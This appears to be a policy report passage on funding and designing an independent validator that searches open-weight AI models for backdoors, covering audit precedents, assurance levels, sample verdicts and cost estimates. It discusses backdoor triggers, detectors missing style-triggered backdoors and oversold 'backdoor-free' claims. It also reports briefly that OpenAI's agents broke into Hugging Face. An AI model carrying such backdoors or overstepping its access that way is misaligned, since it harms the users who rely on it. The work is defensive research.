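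The HCSEC Oversight Board's main difficulty was that the centre couldn't show that British networks were running the code its experts had inspected. In 2018 the board reported that Huawei could not reliably build the same program twice from the same source code. As a result, the board could offer only "limited assurance". A validator that tests an original model while its customers run compressed copies would have the same problem.

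By 2019 the centre had matched eight product builds to their source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes the poor coding and critical vulnerabilities that the centre also found. The centre had to examine five versions of one 5G base station because Huawei supplied different software to different operators. The board again gave only limited assurance, but the NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

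The centre's reporting rules are also worth copying. The centre normally sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national importance, Huawei got the full details later, so that the British side could protect itself first.

Outside pressures still limited the centre's work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that a contractual matter had restricted the NCSC's choice of products to test. American sanctions on Huawei also applied to the centre and delayed some of its tools and equipment. The centre moved into a separate company in November 2020 to escape them. Further sanctions made the NCSC doubt that it could still give enough assurance about some products. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) reports that ministers had ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from public 5G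 networks by the end of 2027.

The centre shows that experts can criticise a company that pays them, if others control the programme and check their independence. Its staff, who numbered 39 at the end of 2020, had Huawei's source code and help from its engineers, but GCHQ had warned in 2008 that nobody could examine over a million lines of code and be confident of finding everything. A model validator would have neither the source material nor the developers' help.

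### Laboratories, antivirus tests and registries

Product-safety laboratories such as UL test products such as electrical goods against published standards. The manufacturer usually pays, and accreditation bodies check the laboratories. This works well when the standard describes the danger, such as a cable that overheats, but no comparable standard exists for a model without backdoors. A certifier can also check the wrong thing. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the quality system of the French breast-implant maker PIP, which was secretly using industrial silicone. TÜV had reviewed procedures and documents but had not tested the implants. A model validator should therefore test the weights and not rely on the developer's paperwork.

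Antivirus testing is closer to what a model validator would do. Independent companies run security products on malware and on harmless files, then publish both detection rates and false alarms. A trade body whose members include testers and antivirus makers sets common standards. In 2015, three testing companies withdrew their ratings of products from the Chinese company Qihoo 360, which had submitted versions that used a different detection engine from the one its customers normally got. A model validator can avoid this trick by testing the file that the public downloads, though the developer's own online service might run something else.

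Software vulnerability registries record known flaws but don't test software. The main one, CVE, gives each publicly known flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs it with US government money, and many software companies assign numbers to flaws in their own products. In April 2025 the funding almost lapsed before the government extended the contract. Semgrep says AI models need an equivalent of independent checks such as CVE. A registry of confirmed backdoor triggers could list the hashes of affected files and their known derivatives, so that the owner of a renamed model could find which triggers to try. It should have more than one funder. A model with no listed triggers could still have a backdoor.

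### AVERI's assurance levels

Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes a new American nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, that wants to make outside audits of leading AI developers effective and universal. It promotes auditing and does not itself search open models for backdoors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

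| Level | Duration | Main access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions through an online interface, some company documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, training logs, part of the training data, staff interviews | Long-running concealment, secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring |
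| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading models and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-1 achievable now, AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at present. They define a leading model as any model up to a year behind the best, which would include the top open models.

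An open-model validator doesn't fit any of these levels. It has full access to the weights from the start, which an auditor of a closed model would get only at AAL-3, but it lacks the company documents and staff interviews that come with AAL-1. The validator would mislead readers if it cited its access to the weights as grounds for claiming "high assurance". If the developer is the suspect, even AAL-2 is inadequate, because its auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

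Some researchers argued in 2025 that outside assessors need more than black-box access, because studying only a model's outputs is like doing biology without a microscope. Open weights already provide that access. Banerjee and Aarne also consider black-box tests unlikely to find backdoors, but they recommend combining white-box tests with audits of the training data, which most open developers don't release. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that, under the EU's code of practice, developers of models with systemic risk should give external evaluators free access for testing. Evaluators of an open model would gain much more from a right to its training data and intermediate versions.

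The validator could encourage developers to share more than their public files by publishing two kinds of result. A basic result would rely on the public files alone. A fuller one would require the training data, versions of the model saved at different stages of training, and enough records to repeat parts of the process. Under Brundage and colleagues' rules on independence, which suit both kinds of result, auditors should disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work on terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. The validator can mostly avoid that last problem by choosing which models to evaluate.

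### Two example verdicts

AVERI's sample conclusion for AAL-1 is a good guide to wording. It begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access" and claims only that the auditors found no evidence of one particular ability. A defensible verdict on an imaginary open model, with invented figures, might read:

> We tested Example-Coder 32B in February 2027. The hashes, software, settings and hardware are attached. We found no hidden conditional behaviour that a second team could reproduce. We tried 40 customer names and 12 dates, and ran the model 3,000 times as an agent with a terminal and email. It made no unrequested uploads, so the rate under those conditions is probably below 1 in 1,000. In our latest blind trial, the same tests found 60 of 100 planted backdoors, but none of the ten triggered by writing style. They also flagged 3 of 300 clean models. We had no training data or clean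 reference model, and we cannot rule out a backdoor. This result covers only the attached files and expires on 31 August 2027.

A verdict that claims too much is shorter:

> Example-Coder 32B has passed all our tests. We certify that it is free of backdoors and safe for business and government use.

No existing test can show that a model is "free of backdoors". "Passed all our tests" is uninformative without the rate at which those tests miss backdoors, and the model's name alone could refer to any of hundreds of compressed or fine-tuned copies. "Safe" also covers things that a backdoor search doesn't examine, such as whether the model helps people break into computers.

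Policymakers can be tempted to overclaim in this way. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* lists backdoors among several risks that are "all measurable", and proposes standards under which a model that passed "would be considered safe". But testers can measure backdoors in this sense only when they already know the trigger.

If the validator finds a possible backdoor, it should report the condition, the behaviour, and how often the behaviour occurs with and without that condition. For example, it might report that the model writes a flawed login page in 62% of runs that name a certain bank and in 14% of other runs. The validator shouldn't call this sabotage without separate evidence of intent.

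### Lawsuits, retaliation and false comfort

A developer might sue a validator for defamation over a false alarm, and a buyer might claim negligence if the validator missed a backdoor. The PIP case shows how uncertain the second risk is. Germany's highest civil court rejected a claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. Narrow wording, full records and a second team's confirmation would help in court. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice. The good-practice condition matters because complete immunity would leave victims of careless testing with no remedy.

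Developers may also retaliate. In 2017, CrowdStrike, whose tests of DeepSeek are described earlier, sued the testing company NSS Labs to stop it publishing results for CrowdStrike's own security software. The court refused to block publication, but NSS withdrew the results in a 2019 settlement and admitted that its test had been incomplete. A lawsuit can pressure a tester into withdrawing its results, but the company suing may also be right that the test was flawed. Giving developers time to reply before publication would catch some of these mistakes.

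An open-model developer can also refuse to answer questions, put pressure on funders, write a licence that restricts testing, or withhold the weights of its next models. Withholding weights would hurt everyone who uses open models, so the possibility might make a validator reluctant to criticise a popular developer. A rule requiring the validator to publish every completed test, whatever the result, would make it harder for the validator to give in to pressure unnoticed.

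The most likely harm from a validator is that buyers become less careful after a clean result. Attackers would value that result most, since it would help get a backdoored model adopted by the organizations that check for backdoors. The validator therefore shouldn't issue a seal or let developers put its name on a model's download page. It could instead list, with each clean result, the precautions buyers should still take. Banerjee and Aarne recommend isolating a possibly compromised model, monitoring its actions and limiting what it may do on its own. After a clean result, a bank following this advice would still have a person review login code the model writes.

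## Who would pay for independent validation

A validator that covered the 200 most-downloaded open models would cost very roughly $13 million a year. That is little compared with what companies spend on AI, but no single company has much reason to pay it.

### Why everyone can wait for someone else

Economists would call a published test result a public good, because any number of companies can use it and the validator can't withhold it from those that didn't pay. Suppose a test costs c dollars and is worth b dollars to each of the n companies that use a model. The test is worthwhile overall if nb > c, but a company will pay for it alone only if b > c. If 1,000 companies would each gain $2,000 from a test that costs $268,000, the total benefit would be $2 million, but any company that paid for the test alone would lose $266,000.

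Some companies test models anyway but keep the results private. According to the safety index project on Manifund, organisations repeat much the same tests, which wastes computing and produces no public overview. If 50 companies each spent $20,000 on similar shallow tests, the total would be $1 million, almost four times the cost of one thorough test.

Developers of open models also have little reason to pay. A company that sells access to a closed model can pass the cost of an audit on to its customers, but the developer of an open model earns nothing from most copies. A clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, so it would attract few users, while a bad result could drive users away. Many derivative models come from hobbyists with no budget.

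### What one thorough test would cost

This estimate assumes that model use costs $1 per million tokens. Detecting a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 prompts takes about 300,000 trials, as calculated earlier. Short trials of 1,000 tokens would use 300 million tokens in total and cost $300. Agent runs use many more tokens because the model processes its earlier work again at each step. At 100,000 tokens each, 300,000 runs would cost $30,000.

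For staff, the estimate uses the planned spending of AVERI, the auditing institute described in the previous section. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. The other figures are assumptions:

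| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short trials | 300,000 trials of 1,000 tokens | $300 |
| Matched coding prompts | 1.25 million programs of 2,000 tokens | $2,500 |
| Agent runs | 300,000 runs of 100,000 tokens | $30,000 |
| White-box analysis | 1,000 hours on rented AI chips at $3 an hour | $3,000 |
| Staff, including the second team | 24 person-weeks | $232,000 |
| Total | | About $268,000 |

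Staff make up about 87% of the total cost. Computing would cost more than staff if the agent runs became eight times as expensive, which could easily happen. A large model might cost several dollars per million tokens. More runs might also be needed, because 300,000 runs cover only one set of conditions, and testing eight sets of tools would cost $240,000. Investigations can use even more computing. METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used about $400,000 in computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

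### A year's work

Thorough tests of all 200 models would cost almost $54 million, at $268,000 each. A cheaper plan would test 20 models thoroughly and screen the other 180. Each screen might include the short trials, the coding prompts and a quick trigger scan, and cost about $3,000 for computing and $9,700 for a week of one person's time.

A blind trial like the previous section's example would add another 400 models to screen.

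| Work | Models | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 20 | $5.4 million |
| Screens | 180 | $2.3 million |
| Blind trial of the screen | 400 | $5.1 million |

The total is about $13 million a year, with around 22 staff. Checking the screen would cost more than twice as much as using it on real models. Holding the trial every second year would cut the average to about $10 million a year, and automating more of the screen would save more. A blind trial of the thorough test on the same scale would cost over $100 million, so the validator would have to run a much smaller one and accept a much less precise error rate. These figures exclude lawsuits and the cost of making the planted models.

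The safety index project shows how cheap testing can be when nobody takes a salary. Its funding request was $13,400 to test more than 20 models in three to four months, although the listed costs add up to $14,300. Most of the money is for computing, and the project's founder has a full-time job elsewhere. Volunteers can run automated tests, but they would struggle to investigate odd results, negotiate with developers and repeat the work every year.

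### What existing evaluators have

METR's operating budget was about $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's nonprofit data page *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. In August 2026, METR announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, according to *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* (Wise, 2026). The article also gives an annualised figure of $142 million, which is misleading because donors often spread commitments over several years and another six months may not bring as much.

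| Organisation | Public figure |
|---|---|
| AVERI | $6.5 million a year planned, with just over half of the two-year total raised by January 2026 |
| METR | $8.2 million budget in 2025, then $71 million in new commitments |
| CAISI | $10–11 million for fiscal 2026, with $28 million requested for 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | An additional £120 million, announced in October 2026 |

The validator would therefore cost about twice as much per year as AVERI planned to spend, and slightly more than CAISI's 2026 budget. The four organisations' budgets show that funders will pay for AI evaluation on this scale, but all four have other work to do, so this doesn't mean that money is available for backdoor searches.

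### Philanthropy

Donors already pay for much of the independent testing of AI. In 2024, the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors, raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

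Grant money can arrive quickly, but it often depends on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, on top of $8.5 million in April 2025 and several smaller grants. If a funder that large changed its priorities, a validator might have to lay off most of its staff.

Future donations also depend partly on the value of AI companies. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Anthropic listed on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

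Such money can create a conflict of interest even without a direct payment. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose wealth supports Coefficient Giving, donated a stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit, and Forbes put it at up to 0.8% of the company. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleges that this compromises METR's assessments of Anthropic. Protos, which published Wise's article, did not check the claim, and Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. A validator of open models would face the opposite conflict, because a donor with shares in closed-model companies could gain if competing free models looked unsafe.

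Evaluators handle these risks differently. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, while AVERI accepts donations from non-executive staff at those companies. METR does use free computing from developers, including the $400,000 in credits OpenAI gave it for the Hugging Face inquiry, which concerned OpenAI's own agents. A validator of open models could avoid this dependence by renting chips from any supplier.

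### Government money

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that a House committee unanimously approved in June would authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. An authorisation only sets a limit, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

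NIST has asked for a smaller increase for CAISI, from the current $11 million to $28 million in 2027, partly to analyse leading Chinese models (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Congress had not settled the 2027 figures by late November, and a temporary funding law was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

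Britain's commitment is larger. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces the extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute without giving a period. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million, enough to run the validator for about 12 years. Among American states, New York has launched a research centre whose work includes independent tests of leading AI systems, according to Daws's *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (2026).

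A government can afford a validator more easily than any other payer, and its citizens benefit whether or not their employers contribute. But ministers and legislators can influence which models the validator tests. A grant for "Chinese models", for example, would leave out the American models used as controls. Several governments could each pay a fixed share for five years, with no say over the list of models. If one withdrew, the validator would lose some funding but stay open.

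### A levy on developers

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed on the website Tech Policy Press that AI companies pay into a shared fund. The plan works as follows:

1. Each leading company contributes a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as 0.05%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, brings together the first members and provides the first money.
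2. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with input from industry and civil society.
3. The fund decides who qualifies as an assessor and which methods they may use.
4. The fund chooses and pays the assessor for each job, so the company under assessment does neither.
5. Assessors who work with only one company rotate after a set period. They can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face penalties.
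6. In the longer term, formal accreditation, cheaper insurance and liability laws give companies more reason to take part.

Koivula and Tlaie put the contribution at $10–50 million, based on capital spending of $19–100 billion by top companies. This is the amount for each company, since 0.05% of $19 billion is $9.5 million. Even $9.5 million would cover three-quarters of the validator's annual cost.

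The case for a shared fund is based on the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. The example is a good argument against letting developers choose and pay their own testers. It is less relevant to a validator that downloads public models without being hired, but selling other services could still create a conflict of interest. A validator that also sold model repairs, as Hirundo does, would profit from finding faults, and one that sold advice to developers might avoid offending them.

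The plan would raise little money from many of the developers whose models need testing:

- **Foreign companies.** Alibaba could afford the levy, but the plan is voluntary, and American companies founded the forum that would organise it. Even a compulsory American levy would be hard to collect from a company that only publishes free files from abroad.
- **Universities and public consortia.** A group that spent $10 million on computing equipment would owe $5,000, which is less than half the cost of one screen.
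- **Makers of derivatives.** Someone who merges two models on a rented machine has no capital spending, so they would owe nothing.

The fund could still test all these models, because testing open weights requires no permission. Koivula and Tlaie do not discuss this, but it would be a simple addition. However, American companies would then be paying to test free models that compete with their own. The shared fund stops a single developer from pressuring its own tester, but the contributors could still collectively prefer bad results for outsiders' models. The selection panel proposed in the previous section, which excludes funders, would guard against this.

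The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system with government oversight. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, and companies that opted in would pay fees. This might suit a closed-model company that wants a credible audit, but the developer of a free model could stay out.

According to Stan, California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, that requires a state agency to certify independent testing organisations by January 2028. Certification could help buyers recognise a competent tester, but it would not by itself fund tests that a model's developer doesn't want.

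### Buyers, hosts and insurers

Koivula and Tlaie open with another precedent, which fits buyers better than developers. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. The association inspected only its members' boilers, whereas anyone can use a validation result for a public model.

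Credit-rating agencies once faced this problem. They sold their ratings to investors until the early 1970s, then began charging the companies they rated. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. The change brought in money but gave agencies a reason to please the companies they were judging.

A validator could publish its results for public models and charge buyers for tests of their own fine-tuned copies, run with the buyer's own tools and customer names. If 80 companies each paid $50,000 a year, it would earn $4 million annually. It should not sell early warnings of a confirmed backdoor, since hospitals and small firms that hadn't subscribed would be left exposed. The main risk to its independence would be a large client that wanted a clean result for a model it couldn't quickly replace, as DoorDash might for one of its Chinese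 models.

Hosting sites and cloud companies could pay a fee on their revenue from open models. A 0.1% fee on a hypothetical $5 billion of revenue would raise $5 million. Collecting it would be easy because few companies would pay, but each could threaten to leave if the validator flagged a popular model. A site that distributes files for free would pay little, even if it hosted most of the downloads. Free computing would be easier to arrange. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to a new British AI laboratory for biosecurity, according to HM Treasury. However, the validator's main cost is staff, and credits can't be used for salaries.

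Insurers may have a stronger interest in testing than any single user. If thousands of policyholders run the same backdoored model, one trigger could lead them all to claim at once. American car insurers already fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. In AI, the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, has donated to AVERI. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, told Kahn that the insurance industry was "moving quickly" and might require audits before covering businesses that rely on AI. An insurer might prefer a strict validator if it could refuse claims involving a flagged model, so policies should specify in advance how a flag affects cover. Koivula and Tlaie caution that AI losses could be global, which would make them harder to insure than car accidents.

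### Prizes

Prizes can pay for better testing methods. In November 2026, a Cornell team won $10 million over several years from the Laude Institute to build tools for public debate and for independent tests of the AI systems that take part in it (*Cornell team wins $10M to build tools for trust and public debate*, 2026). A similar award could pay for a new backdoor detector, but a one-off prize is a poor way to fund tests that need repeating after every release.

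A bounty for each backdoor would also pay nothing for a careful search that found none. Someone might plant a backdoor in an obscure derivative model and claim the reward for finding it, though limiting the bounty to widely used official releases would prevent most such fraud. Even then, bounties are better suited to public puzzles such as Jane Street's, where the organisers know that a backdoor exists.

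### Three ways to combine the money

No single source offers steady income, wide coverage and independence, so a validator would probably need several. The incomes below are illustrations:

| Arrangement | Income per year | Independence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations pay for public tests, and buyers pay for tests of their own copies | $10 million: $6 million in grants and $4 million from 80 buyers | Good if no donor dominates and a separate team serves buyers | Wide for popular models, including foreign ones |
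| A developer levy and cloud fees go into a shared fund | $15–55 million: $10–50 million from one large developer and $5 million in cloud fees | Protected from single companies, but not from the industry as a whole | Wide only if the fund tests models from developers that don't contribute |
| Several governments pay fixed shares, and insurers add to them | $13 million: $10 million from governments and $3 million from insurers | Protected from developers, but exposed to foreign policy | Wide if the grant doesn't name countries |

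The first arrangement is the easiest to start because it needs no new law or agreement between competitors. Its $10 million would be just enough for the plan with a blind trial every second year. The levy could raise the most, but while it remained voluntary, companies could stop paying after an embarrassing result. The government arrangement would be the most stable once set up, but it could take years to negotiate.

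Starting with the first arrangement and adding government shares later would be sensible. The validator could accept no more than a quarter of its income from any one payer and keep a year's spending in reserve. Under the $10 million plan, losing the largest payer would leave it with $7.5 million a year, and the reserve could cover the $2.5 million gap for four years.
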